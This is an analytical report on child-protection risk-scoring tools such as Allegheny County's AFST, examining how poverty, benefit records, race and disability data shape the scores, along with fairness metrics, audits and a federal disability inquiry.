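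The comparison with better-off reported children is weaker than it looks. Poverty itself harms health and schooling, so a poor child might do worse than a richer one even if the report about the poor child was baseless. The comparison with unreported poor children is more convincing, because the reported children did worse even though both groups were poor.

### The dispute over surveillance bias

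Critics of child protection argue that poor families are constantly watched. *The Surveillance Tentacles of the Child Welfare System* (Baughman, Coles and colleagues, 2021) describes doctors, social services and other helpers as part of a network that watches some families far more than others. *Inequities in Child Protective Services Contact Between Black and White Children* (Thomas, Waldfogel and Williams, 2023) makes the same argument about benefit programmes, which examine a family's behaviour, resources and relationships.

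Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, tested the claim that contact with mental-health or social services inflates reporting by 50% or more. They used 825,763 national records and counted the repeat reports that came only from workers in those services, since any reports generated by the workers' surveillance would appear there. They concluded that the concern was exaggerated, as the paper's subtitle, "A Tempest in a Teapot", indicates.

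Figures in Jones Harden and Berger's review allow a rough check. Social-service workers make about 10% of US reports and mental-health workers about 6%. In Wisconsin, 76% of families under investigation had received food stamps in the previous year. We can assume that 76 of every 100 reports nationally concern families on food stamps, that all 16 of the workers' reports are about these families, and that nobody else would have noticed the children in those 16 reports. The workers would then raise the number of reports about families on food stamps from 60 to 76, an increase of 27%. Even on these extreme assumptions, the effect is far too small to double a family's odds of a report.

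Jones Harden and Berger also doubt that claiming benefits now leads to much observation of a family, because SNAP and TANF no longer require home inspections and seldom require a face-to-face assessment. One of Thomas and colleagues' own results supports this doubt. They analysed interviews with the mothers of 2,624 children in 20 large cities and found that families had less contact with child protection in states where TANF reached a larger share of poor residents. Closer observation of claimants should have produced more contact. However, the cities were in only 15 states, and states with generous welfare may differ in other ways.

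A nurse's visit is more intrusive than a benefit claim. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment* describes a randomised trial in which nurses regularly visited disadvantaged young women from pregnancy onwards. The nurses had more chances to notice maltreatment, yet the trial found that the programme reduced reports to child protection, its measure of maltreatment. The paper also warns of an opposite error, "liberal bias", in which professionals may hold back from reporting a family because they are already working on the problem or do not want to lose the mother's trust.

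The evidence so far concerns how often helpers see poor families. There is less evidence on whether people are also quicker to report a poor family than a rich one for the same behaviour. In experiments with invented case descriptions, participants' judgements about abuse and neglect varied with the family's income and race. Jones Harden and Berger found no large, rigorous studies that compare real reports about otherwise identical rich and poor families. They concluded that surveillance bias is not a major cause of the disparities, but there are almost no data to show this for the decision to report.

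One older study did find a difference by income. Hampton and Newberger (1985) examined suspected maltreatment identified by American hospitals, and the cases that hospitals did not report came disproportionately from higher-income families (cited in Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). A model trained on official records would not have learned from those cases. Drake and colleagues' test also does not cover reports by the police, who make about a fifth of all reports and watch poor neighbourhoods more closely.

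### When poverty counts as neglect

American law usually defines neglect as a failure to provide enough food, clothing, shelter, supervision, schooling or medical care. Most definitions ignore the parent's intentions. Suppose an employer calls a mother in for an overnight shift and she cannot find or afford a sitter. She must either leave her child alone or risk losing the job that pays the rent. The example comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that campaigns for more generous benefits, in its review of 19 studies, *Income Support Helps Families Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement* (2026).

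By 2025, 28 states had written an exception for poverty into their definitions of neglect. The exceptions are hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a lack of money was the only cause. Jones Harden and Berger doubt that tighter wording would help. A law could limit the hours a child may spend alone or the meals a child may miss, but reporters and caseworkers could hardly apply such a rule. New York's form uses one answer for parents "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's needs, so it does not distinguish a lack of money from other causes.

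Few neglect cases involve poverty and nothing else, however. In a 2024 study, Palmer and colleagues examined what investigators had recorded:

| Recorded in the case | Share of neglect investigations |
|---|---|
| Substance use | 41% |
| Alleged physical or sexual abuse, or an absent parent | 29% |
| Violence between partners | 21% |
| Mental-health problems | 18% |
| At least one of these | More than 75% |

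About 99% of investigations for physical neglect, such as inadequate food or housing, included at least one of these problems. This is strong evidence that agencies do not mostly investigate parents just for lacking necessities such as food. Poverty may still have mattered, because a depressed mother with money can pay for a nanny and a therapist, while a poor mother with the same depression may be reported. Investigators also look for such problems once a case is open, so they will find some that had little to do with the original complaint. Up to a quarter of neglect investigations included none of these problems.

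Neglect also covers much more than material deprivation. According to the Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal's *Research Watch*, 47% of the children whom NIS-4 classified as harmed by neglect had suffered educational neglect, such as a parent allowing persistent truancy, and 38% had suffered physical neglect, with some children in both groups. Poverty can contribute to truancy, for instance if a teenager stays at home to look after a younger child, but less directly than it contributes to a lack of food.

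### What extra money does

To find out whether low income causes maltreatment, researchers look for changes in income that families did not cause. The table covers the main studies. The Flint figures come from *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2026), the minimum-wage figure comes from a 2017 study by Raissian and Bullinger, and the rest come from the two reviews.

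| Source of money | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Child support, Wisconsin | Random assignment of families on TANF to receive all or part of what the absent parent paid | $101 to $180 more a year; about 10% fewer families investigated over two years |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, US single mothers | States and years with more and less generous credits | Per $1,000: 8–10% fewer investigated; 3–4% less neglectful behaviour; no change in abusive behaviour |
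| Child-related tax benefits, California | Babies born just before and just after the end of the tax year | Per $1,000: 3% fewer investigated and 8% fewer days in foster care by age three |
| Oil dividend, Alaska | Birth dates on either side of the cut-off, and payments of different sizes | Per $1,000: 10% fewer reported and 15% fewer with a substantiated report by age three |
| Welfare cut, Denmark | Families on welfare before and after a reform | 30% less monthly income; 25% more likely to have a child placed |
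| Minimum wage, US | States before and after increases | Per extra $1 an hour: 9.6% fewer neglect reports |
| Easier access to food stamps, US | States with looser and stricter rules | Per 1% rise in the caseload: 2–3% fewer children in foster care after a substantiated report |
| Rx Kids cash, Flint, Michigan | Flint and similar cities, before and after the programme | 7.0 percentage points (32%) fewer infants investigated by six months |

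The effects run in the same direction in every programme, though the programmes work very differently. A tax credit rewards employment and food stamps do not, so a change in parents' work cannot easily explain all the results. The estimated sizes of the effects are less reliable. Wisconsin's families gained at most $180 a year, yet investigations fell by as much as they did in Alaska with $1,000. Part of the effect may have come from better relations with fathers who could see their money reaching their children. The food-stamp estimate is harder to believe. Looser rules mainly admit families who are slightly less poor, and it would be surprising if adding one such family for every hundred on food stamps reduced foster placements by 2% to 3%. States that loosened their rules were probably changing in other ways too.

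Rx Kids gives every expectant mother in Flint $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year, whatever her income. Before it began in January 2024, 21.7% of the city's infants had been the subject of a maltreatment investigation by six months of age. Among babies born in 2024 the figure was 15.5%, while in 21 similar cities it rose from 19.5% to 20.6%. Agarwal and colleagues weighted those cities so that their earlier trend matched Flint's. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 1.0 to 12.9 percentage points, and there is only one year of results. Substantiated cases fell by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

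Most of these outcomes are investigations, which should fall under all three explanations when families have more money. A few outcomes are harder to attribute to scrutiny. Among Alaskan families with a first report, larger payments were associated with fewer child deaths by age five. In the tax-credit study, mothers reported less neglect when describing their own behaviour. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also cites studies as suggestive evidence that more generous tax credits reduced hospital admissions for abusive head injuries and emergency visits for maltreatment.

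Income could explain most of the doubled odds in St. Louis or only a modest part, depending on how strongly it affects the risk of a report. If each extra $1,000 a year multiplies that risk by 0.97, as in California, the risk halves with about $23,000 of extra income. If the multiplier is 0.90, as in Alaska, it halves with about $7,000. Families who leave welfare might well gain $7,000 but would seldom gain $23,000. The rest of the gap would come from other differences between the families, such as illness or addiction, and from scrutiny.

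Baby's First Years, a recent American trial of monthly cash payments, had mixed results. It randomly assigned 1,000 poor mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers with low incomes* (Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found that the larger payment did not significantly reduce the hardship mothers reported. Mothers who received it read and played with their children more often, but their distress rose slightly, if it changed at all. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement after four years in the mothers' mental or physical health or in the children's physical health.

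These results count against the theory that modest sums protect children by calming their parents. They do not show that cash fails to prevent maltreatment, because the trial has no published findings on maltreatment. In another trial, comparing payments of $1,000 and $50 a month, the larger payment improved parenting scores, perhaps because parents used less physical punishment and supervised their children better.

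New trials may provide better evidence. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Child Maltreatment* describes a randomised trial that will directly test whether monthly cash payments prevent maltreatment. The trial's premise is that therapy and parenting programmes have reduced abuse more than neglect because neglect has more to do with hardship than with parents' psychology. A large trial for families already involved with child protection also began in Illinois in 2025.

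### Neglect, physical abuse and the three explanations

In cases of physical neglect, real harm is almost impossible to separate from what the law defines as neglect. A child who goes hungry because the family has no money is suffering and also meets the legal definition. Extra money would both help the child and remove the legal problem. People disagree less about the facts of such cases than about whether to respond with an investigation or a grocery voucher.

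Lack of supervision can result directly from poverty, as when a parent cannot pay for childcare, or from other causes, as when the parent is drunk. Official categories often put both cases under neglect, and none of the income studies in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' review separates types of neglect. The finding that money reduces neglect may therefore be true of only some types.

Physical abuse is a better test than neglect, because no state treats an injury such as a broken arm as an effect of poverty. The threefold gap in abuse in NIS-4 must come from more harm, more scrutiny or both. The gap in neglect is much larger, at sevenfold, which suggests that definitions and material want account for much of the difference. The effect of money on abuse is also less certain than its effect on neglect. The California study found that tax benefits reduced both physical abuse and neglect,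 while the study of single mothers found no change in abusive behaviour. In Flint, investigations fell by about 36% for neglect and 29% for everything else, but neither fall was statistically significant on its own. Few studies have looked at sexual or emotional abuse, and those in the think tank's review found no significant effect.

The evidence therefore supports a real link between poverty and harm, strongest for neglect and probable for physical abuse. Scrutiny by social-service and mental-health workers is unlikely to be the main reason poor families are reported more often. But the evidence doesn't rule out that teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbours apply a lower threshold for reporting poor families. Even a modest bias in their reports would distort a risk model's scores.

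### When help raises the score

If poverty causes some maltreatment and benefits relieve poverty, receiving benefits can predict maltreatment even though benefits help prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit cuts a poor family's risk of harming a child from 10% to 9%, and that 700 of 1,000 poor families claim it. Another 9,000 families are too well off to qualify.

| | Families | Families that harm a child | Rate |
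|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, on the benefit | 700 | 63 | 9% |
| Poor, not claiming | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Better off | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |

A model whose only input is whether a family claims the benefit will compare the claimants' rate of 9% with 2.3%, the rate for the other two groups together (210 out of 9,300). It will score claimants as about four times as risky, although the benefit lowers the risk for every one of them. A model that also includes each family's income can compare poor claimants with poor non-claimants, and will give the benefit a small negative weight. However, administrative data seldom include a reliable income figure.

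The same reasoning may explain Allegheny County's disputed statement that benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Its model was trained on families reported for suspected maltreatment, and if they resemble Wisconsin's, most were already poor. In such a group, a family with no benefit record is more likely to be poor and going without help than to be well off. When a model scores all newborns, or all families in a district, the comparison includes more well-off families, so receiving benefits is more likely to raise the score.

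In the invented example, if a poor family gave up the benefit, its predicted risk would fall from 9% to 2.3% while its true risk rose from 9% to 10%. The score would therefore give poor families an incentive to give up a benefit that lowers their risk. It would also expose families who claim the benefit to the kind of scrutiny that claiming food stamps no longer brings, because the benefit office's records would affect whether an investigator visits.

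For the use of benefit records to deter parents from claiming, they would have to know that the score includes those records, believe that claiming raises it, and fear an investigation more than they need the money. Most of the New York parents whom Washington interviewed did not know that the agency used algorithms. But a rumour could have the same effect as knowledge, and a parent who has heard that benefits "count against you" will not be reassured by an explanation of how the model's weights overlap.

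Kelley Fong's *Concealment and Constraint* (2019) provides the closest evidence, from interviews with 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. Many feared child protection services. The mothers generally still used clinics, schools and social services, but they hid their hardship and troubles at home from staff, and so missed help that staff might have offered. Immigration policy provides a rough parallel. When the US government proposed in 2018 to count more benefits against applicants for residence permits, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said in an Urban Institute survey that they or a relative had avoided a benefit for fear of the consequences.

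Neither study measured whether a child-protection score reduces benefit claims. Fong's interviews were not about algorithms, and the immigrants faced a widely publicised rule with an obvious penalty. Deterrence is plausible, but its size is unknown. Allegheny County could test for it by comparing its food-stamp and TANF claims with those of similar counties after August 2016, when the tool started, and again after January 2018, when *Wired* published Eubanks's criticism. A drop after the second date but not the first would suggest that publicity deters families more than the tool itself does.

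Much of the problem comes from means-testing, which makes a benefit record a marker of poverty. Rx Kids pays mothers in Flint regardless of income, and nearly every eligible mother takes the money. A record of the payment would therefore hardly help a model distinguish between Flint families, and refusing the money would not lower a mother's risk score.

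## How the predictors carry ethnicity and disability

A benefit record that marks a family as poor is also a clue to its ethnicity, because poverty is more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Some records also indicate disability. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for example, goes mostly to people who are both poor and disabled. A model can therefore score families partly by ethnicity or disability even if its developers include neither as a predictor. The AFST's developers left race out of the tool but wrote in 2017 that it was "still a factor", because other predictors such as criminal history are closely tied to race.

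### Ethnicity without an ethnicity variable

A person's address partly indicates their ethnicity because neighbourhoods are segregated. A birth paid for by Medicaid also gives some indication, because poverty rates differ between ethnic groups. The same is true of earlier maltreatment reports and jail terms, because reporting and policing are unequal. Version 2 of the AFST has 25 variables on jail and juvenile probation alone.

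Each record alone is weak evidence of a child's ethnicity, but a few together are much stronger evidence. Suppose that 40% of the children reported in a county are Black and the rest are white. The invented figures below show how common three records are in each group.

| Record | Black children | White children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a poor ZIP code | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | 80% | 40% | 2 |
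| Parent has an earlier report | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

Before we look at any records, the odds that a child is Black are 40 to 60. For a child with all three records, we multiply by 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which gives 300 to 60, or a probability of 83%. (This assumes that the three records are unrelated to each other within each group.)

If Black children in the old data were placed in care more often than white children with otherwise identical records, the fitting procedure can reduce its errors by giving more weight to records that are more common among Black families. It does this without estimating any family's ethnicity, so white families with the same records also get higher scores.

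### Telling a proxy from a predictor

Proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking variable's weight in a model comes from its link to a protected trait such as race. A variable that predicts the outcome within every group is not a proxy in this sense, even if it is more common in one group.

In the next example, a county has 1,000 reported Black children and 1,000 reported white children. A certain record appears in the files of 600 of the Black children and 200 of the white children. The columns show placement rates under two assumptions about that record.

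| | The record only tracks race | The record predicts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Black children with the record | 12% | 12% |
| Black children without it | 12% | 6% |
| White children with the record | 6% | 12% |
| White children without it | 6% | 6% |
| All children with the record | 10.5% | 12% |
| All children without it | 8% | 6% |

A developer who looked only at the bottom two rows would keep the record in both cases. The developer can test whether the record merely tracks race by adding race to the model. In the left-hand column, the record's weight would then fall to zero. The developer can test whether the record predicts by itself by checking, on cases held back from training, whether it separates higher-risk from lower-risk children within each group. In the right-hand column, it does so equally well in both groups. Black children would still have a higher average predicted risk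 (9.6%, against 7.2% for white children) because more of them have the record.

Most real records probably fall between the two columns. Passing the second test doesn't make a record fair. If caseworkers remove children too readily from parents who have been to jail, a jail record will predict placement in both groups even if those children are in no extra danger.

Both tests need data on race, so an agency that deletes race from its files to avoid discrimination can no longer use them to check for discrimination.

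### Allegheny's trial with and without race

Allegheny County decided to use race as a predictor only if it made the model substantially more accurate, so the developers built version 1 with and without race. The county's Department of Human Services published the results, including the make-up of the group that the tool would mark for "mandatory" investigation, about the riskiest quarter of cases.

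| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, placement model | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| AUC, repeat-report model | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| Deaths and near-deaths in the mandatory group | 49% | 49% |
| Mandatory group later placed (two years) | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Black share of the mandatory group | 56.3% | 51.4% |
| Black share of the low-risk group | 15.0% | 19.3% |

Leaving race out barely reduced accuracy, because the other records already contained most of the information that race could add. The small drop in the placement model's AUC could easily be due to chance, since the developers tested the two versions on different random samples. They recommended the version without race, and the county adopted it.

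Removing race from the model changed the racial make-up of the mandatory group slightly, though more than it changed the accuracy. Black children were 37.1% of all cases. Their share of the mandatory group was about 19 percentage points higher than that with race in the model, and about 14 points higher without it. Removing race therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap, and the remaining predictors produced the rest.

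The trial results are not enough to determine how much of that remainder was proxy discrimination, because the developers did not publish how the other weights changed when they removed race.

The published shares do imply that the race-blind version would put about 33% of Black children and 19% of other children in the mandatory group. In use, it did almost exactly that. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the tool's scores from August 2016 to May 2018. They found that it marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation, according to Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). Erin Dalton, by then the director of the county's human services department, called the study's scenario "hypothetical", because staff can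 override the tool. That is a fair point about who gets investigated, but the scores themselves were unequal, and the county could have predicted by how much. (Whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap in staff decisions is a separate question, on which Rittenhouse and colleagues report a reduction.)

Other places have handled race differently. Ho and Burke report in *Not magic* that Oregon's former tool used the child's race and then applied a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. Including race raised the Black share of the top group in Allegheny's trial, whereas Oregon used it to counteract bias. Douglas County, Colorado, tested race as a predictor and left it out. In Los Angeles, the AFST's developers excluded criminal history, ZIP codes and other geographic data because of local concern about racial bias, but they kept using such data in Pittsburgh. When Ho and Burke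 asked about the inconsistency, the developers pointed to their published methods.

### How accurate the scores are for each group

The team published its early work on fairness with the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). In this work, the team first noticed the slightly high scores of non-Black children. They also found a second mistake in the original tests of version 1, besides the splitting of siblings between training and test data. The developers had chosen the variables using all the records, including those they later used for testing. With both mistakes corrected, a copy of the model had an AUC of 0.74. (The figure of 0.70 sometimes given for version 1 belongs to a simpler regression that used all 800 or so variables.)

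The same pattern appeared in version 2, for which Vaithianathan and colleagues published these figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 74.4% (72.8–76.0) | 77.4% (75.6–79.1) |
| Relative risk of placement, flagged against unflagged | 3.10 (2.73–3.53) | 3.20 (2.70–3.73) |

The tool ranks non-Black children slightly more accurately than Black children. The AUC intervals overlap a little, but both models in version 1 had a gap in the same direction, so the difference probably isn't due to chance.

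With the simpler model, a flagged Black child was 3.10 times as likely to go into placement as an unflagged Black child, and the ratio for non-Black children was nearly the same. With XGBoost, one of the more complex methods the team tried, the ratios were 2.54 for Black children and 3.33 for non-Black children. The team wanted similar accuracy for both groups, so the smaller gap was a point in favour of the simpler model.

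The team took the similar ratios as a sign that the model was not miscalibrated by race. But a relative risk compares children only with others in their own group. Suppose 60% of flagged children and 20% of unflagged children go into placement in one group, and 30% and 10% do in another. The relative risk is 3 in both, but flagged children in the first group are twice as likely to be placed as those in the second. To check calibration, the team had to compare the placement rates of flagged children directly. That comparison showed the small discrepancy that made the team think non-Black children were scoring too high.

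"Too high" here means too high as a prediction of placement. If caseworkers remove Black children at a lower level of danger than other children, as Dinh suggested, non-Black children's scores could be about right, or even too low, as a measure of danger.

It is harder to tell what share of the flagged children were Black, because the version 2 report describes the same figure, 36.8%, in two ways. A table gives it as the share of flagged children who were Black, while the accompanying text gives it as the share of Black children whom the tool flagged as high-risk. The text's version is more plausible because it is close to the 33% in version 1. If the table is right, the tool flagged Black children less often than other children, since they made up 44% of the records behind version 2. That would reverse the pattern in version 1, and the developers don't mention a reversal.

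A separate study, described in the Pulitzer Center article, estimated that if the tool had made the decisions alone and screened in about as many calls as the staff did, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of the others.

### Why fair predictions can produce unequal false alarms

A formula shows why an equally reliable flag still produces more false alarms in the group with more placements:

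false-positive rate = s × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

Here p is the share of families with a later placement, s is the share of those families that the tool flags (its sensitivity), and v is the share of flagged families with a later placement (its positive predictive value). Out of N families, the tool correctly flags s × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N families without a placement gives the formula.

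If s and v are the same in both groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ, and it is larger in the group where placement is more common. The false-positive rates are then equal only if the placement rates are equal or the tool makes no wrong flags.

The invented figures below describe two groups of 1,000 children. The upper half shows how the tool performs when judged by placement, as an agency would judge it. The lower half assumes that the same number of children in each group were really in danger. In group A, a quarter of the placements were unnecessary. In group B, all 100 placements were justified, but the agency missed another 50 children in danger. The tool flagged those 50 no more often than other unplaced children.

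| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children placed | 200 | 100 |
| Children flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged children who were placed | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| False-positive rate, judged by placement | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| Children in danger | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged children who were in danger | 75 (38%) | 53 (53%) |
| False-positive rate, judged by danger | 125 of 850 (14.7%) | 47 of 850 (5.5%) |

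A flag is equally reliable in both groups when judged by placement, and the unequal false-positive rates follow from the arithmetic. The agency could equalise the rates by flagging more children in group B. Suppose it flagged 173 children in that group and 60 of them were later placed. The group's false-positive rate would rise to 12.5%, but only 35% of its flagged children would later be placed, compared with 50% in group A. A screener would then have to remember that a flag indicates a lower chance of placement for a child in group B.

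Measured against actual danger, the tool is less reliable for group A. Because the groups have the same rate of danger, the formula allows a better tool to have both equal false-positive rates and equally reliable flags. An agency that defends its unequal false-positive rates as mathematically necessary is therefore assuming that placement rates measure danger fairly, which is the point in dispute. The defence would hold if children in group A really were in danger twice as often.

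Chouldechova and colleagues proposed separating these disagreements with an "oracle test", in which one considers whether an objection would still stand if the model predicted its target perfectly. Perfect prediction would resolve a complaint about poor accuracy, but not a complaint that caseworkers remove Black children too readily, because a model that perfectly predicted placement would predict the unjustified removals too.

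### Racial gaps among equally poor families

Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who later helped build the AFST, and three colleagues wrote the best-known study of how much of the racial gap is due to poverty. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2013) linked the birth records of all children born in California in 2002 to child-protection records up to age five. Black children were more than twice as likely as white children to be the subject of a report, have a substantiated finding and enter foster care.

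The researchers then adjusted for health and for signs of income on the birth record, such as whether public insurance had paid for the birth. Among poor children, the gap reversed, and Black children had a lower risk at all three stages than similar white children. The British studies found a similar reversal in the most deprived neighbourhoods.

People draw opposite lessons from this result. To those who favour risk models, it suggests that Black children enter the system more often mainly because more of them are poor, not because officials treat them worse than equally poor white children. Predictors linked to poverty would then identify real need, and removing them could leave poor children of every race less protected. Putnam-Hornstein has since argued, in a paper co-written for a group that the conservative American Enterprise Institute convened, that maltreatment itself is more common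 in some racial groups.

Critics can use the same finding to argue that leaving race out of a model achieves very little. If signs of low income account for the racial gap in the records, a model built on those signs will reproduce it. The researchers could hold income constant to compare families with similar incomes, but a hotline tool raises the score of every family with a poverty marker, and Black families are more likely to have one.

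Both arguments fit the data. Which one matters more depends on how strongly poverty predicts harm and how strongly it predicts scrutiny. The California study can't separate the two because all three of its outcomes come from the agencies. The lower adjusted risk could mean that poor Black parents harm their children less often than poor white parents do, or that people overlook more of the harm to poor Black children.

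A race-blind model built on California's births would tend to overstate the recorded risk of poor Black children compared with poor white children, whereas in Allegheny non-Black children scored slightly too high. These findings don't contradict each other, because the California study covered every birth and the Allegheny study covered only children who had been reported. But an agency can't assume that a fairness result from elsewhere will apply to its own families.

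### Māori children in New Zealand

New Zealand's 2012 model would have scored only families on benefits. If one ethnic group claims benefits more often, a larger share of its children are scored, before any predictor has an effect. Suppose that half of Māori children and a quarter of other children were in benefit families, and that the model's false-positive rate was 11% for claimants in both groups. Roughly 5.5% of all Māori children without a finding would get a false alarm, compared with 2.8% of other children, even though the error rate among claimants was the same.

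Emily Keddell, a professor of social work at Otago University, analysed the proposal and concluded that it would probably have led officials to flag more Māori families and added to the stigma they face. The government abandoned the plan. Vaithianathan told the Associated Press that her team was open to criticism from communities and that she had worked extensively with Māori researchers.

More recently, Barmomanesh (2025), in the thesis *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, built several models from New Zealand's national child-protection, benefit, sentencing, mental-health and census records. Barmomanesh added data sources in five steps, examined accuracy and ethnic gaps at each one, and then tried to reduce the difference in error rates between Māori and other children. Barmomanesh found that accuracy and fairness were hard to balance, and that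 the difficulty depended partly on which records were linked and which method was used. The thesis also lists the trade-off between equal error rates and calibration as a limitation, so the conflict in the formula arises in practice too.

### How records reveal disability

Version 1 of the AFST had four SSI variables in its placement model. Two described the alleged perpetrator, who is often a parent, one described another child in the report, and one described another person. The county told Ho and Burke that it used SSI partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. That may be a good reason to count a child's SSI, but three of the four variables were not about children.

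Version 2 dropped SSI along with the other benefit data. According to Ho and Burke, the county has since removed birth records as well, which would have removed the variable for a Medicaid-funded birth.

Mental-health records reveal disability more directly. Version 1 counted treatment events by type of diagnosis and added them up for everyone in the report. One of its variables covered "neurotic disorders", an old term for conditions such as anxiety, and the tool has at times used diagnoses of schizophrenia and mood disorders. Version 2 mostly replaced the diagnoses with whether a person had any history of treatment and how many days had passed since the last service. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group calculated that using county mental-health and similar services could raise a child's score by up to three points, enough to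 move it from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk protocol.

These records measure treatment rather than illness. A mother who sees a counsellor at a public clinic for depression has a record, while an equally depressed mother who gets no treatment has none, although the first mother's children may well be safer. The variable may therefore be a poor guide to which parents are unwell, and an even poorer guide to which are coping.

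Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objects to using any disability data in these models because parents can't change a disability and it isn't something they have done to a child. She told Ho and Burke that there was no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates, although these parents are over-represented in the system. Putnam-Hornstein replied in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that she knew of no risk assessment in child welfare, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use.

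Putnam-Hornstein is right that some conditions can affect a child's safety. A parent in a psychotic crisis, for example, may be unable to look after a baby. A caseworker can ask about the crisis and who else is at home, but a count of past appointments shows neither. The case for using such records therefore rests on how well they predict placement, a decision that may reflect prejudice against disabled parents.

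Disability proxies are also harder to test for than racial ones. Allegheny County had data on race, so its developers could fit the model with and without race as a predictor. Agencies mostly learn of a disability through the services a person uses. They have no list of disabled parents who use no services, so they can't easily separate the effect of the disability from the effect of being in the records.

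### The Justice Department's inquiry

The AFST's use of disability data led to a federal civil-rights inquiry. Its best-known complainants are Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh couple. Lauren has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. In 2021, during a shortage of baby formula, their seven-month-old daughter stopped taking her bottles. They took her to hospital on their doctor's advice. She recovered there, and the county then placed her in foster care.

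When a social worker asked Andrew how often he fed the baby, he said twice a day, and the worker scolded him. He had answered literally and struggled to explain that her mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too. If misunderstandings like this contribute to removals, a model trained on placements will learn to associate signs of disability with higher risk.

The case is much weaker evidence about the tool. The county won't disclose whether the family had a high score, and a hospital's report about a dehydrated baby would probably have led to an investigation whatever the score. The couple's lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". If so, someone saw the score who was not supposed to, but Frank's account is second-hand.

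Federal civil-rights lawyers began asking about the tool in autumn 2022, after an AP investigation, and encouraged people with concerns to file complaints. Frank filed one for Andrew Hackney that October. In January 2023 the county said it still had not heard from the Justice Department, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Frank told the ABA Journal that a formal investigation opened in February 2023. She also filed or helped with two other families' complaints, which involved mental illness and recovery from addiction.

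The legal question is whether the tool breaches the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars public bodies from discriminating on grounds of disability. The Justice Department gave some idea of its approach in its findings against Arizona's child-protection agency, which it criticised for delaying a child's return to a mother with autism because of "stereotypes and speculation, not specific things the mother did". The published criticism concerned staff decisions. It is unclear whether the department would object in the same way to a statistical score, which also generalises from other people's cases but is only one part of a decision.

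The department has declined to comment on the Allegheny inquiry. As of December 2026 it does not appear to have announced a finding, settlement or closure, and the last detailed public account of the case dates from the winter of 2023–24. The county's web page describes the tool as still in use and does not mention the investigation.

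## Audits of tools in use and their effect on decisions

The Justice Department has published no findings on the AFST, but researchers have examined it and several similar tools. Some have checked whether the scores are unequal between groups. Others have checked whether staff make more or less equal decisions with the scores than without them. The two checks can give opposite results, as these invented figures show.

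| Who decides | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without a score | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| The score alone | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Staff who see the score | 48% | 42% | 6 points |

A researcher who examined only the scores would correctly report a gap of 20 points, twice the 10-point gap in the decisions staff made without the tool. Comparing decisions before and after the tool arrived would also correctly show that the gap had shrunk from 10 points to 6.

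Neither result would show whether children were safer. An agency can narrow the gap between two groups by overlooking danger in one group or by investigating families in the other without good reason. The most useful studies therefore also track what happens to the children, preferably using records that the agency did not write.

### The civil-liberties audit of the AFST

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human-rights questions, published an audit of the AFST's design. They focused on choices that look technical: using variables that never expire, pooling records from a whole household, and setting the cut-offs that turn a probability into a label.

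If a father spent a month in jail at 19, a permanent jail variable still counts it when he is 40. The variable may well improve the predictions a little, but he cannot lower that part of his score.

Pooling makes a child's score depend on the records of everyone named in the report, including adults the mother cannot control. Using the highest score among the children also tends to give larger families higher scores. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one child scored 18 or more would be 15% for one child, 28% for two, 39% for three and 48% for four. Siblings share most of their records, so the real increase is smaller. Using the highest score probably also widens the racial gap, since Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports involving Black children tended to name more children than other reports in the same risk band.

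According to the audit's estimate, using mental-health and similar services could add up to three points to a score. The effect of that increase depends on the cut-offs, since a rise from 15 to 18 makes an investigation the default while a rise from 5 to 8 triggers nothing.

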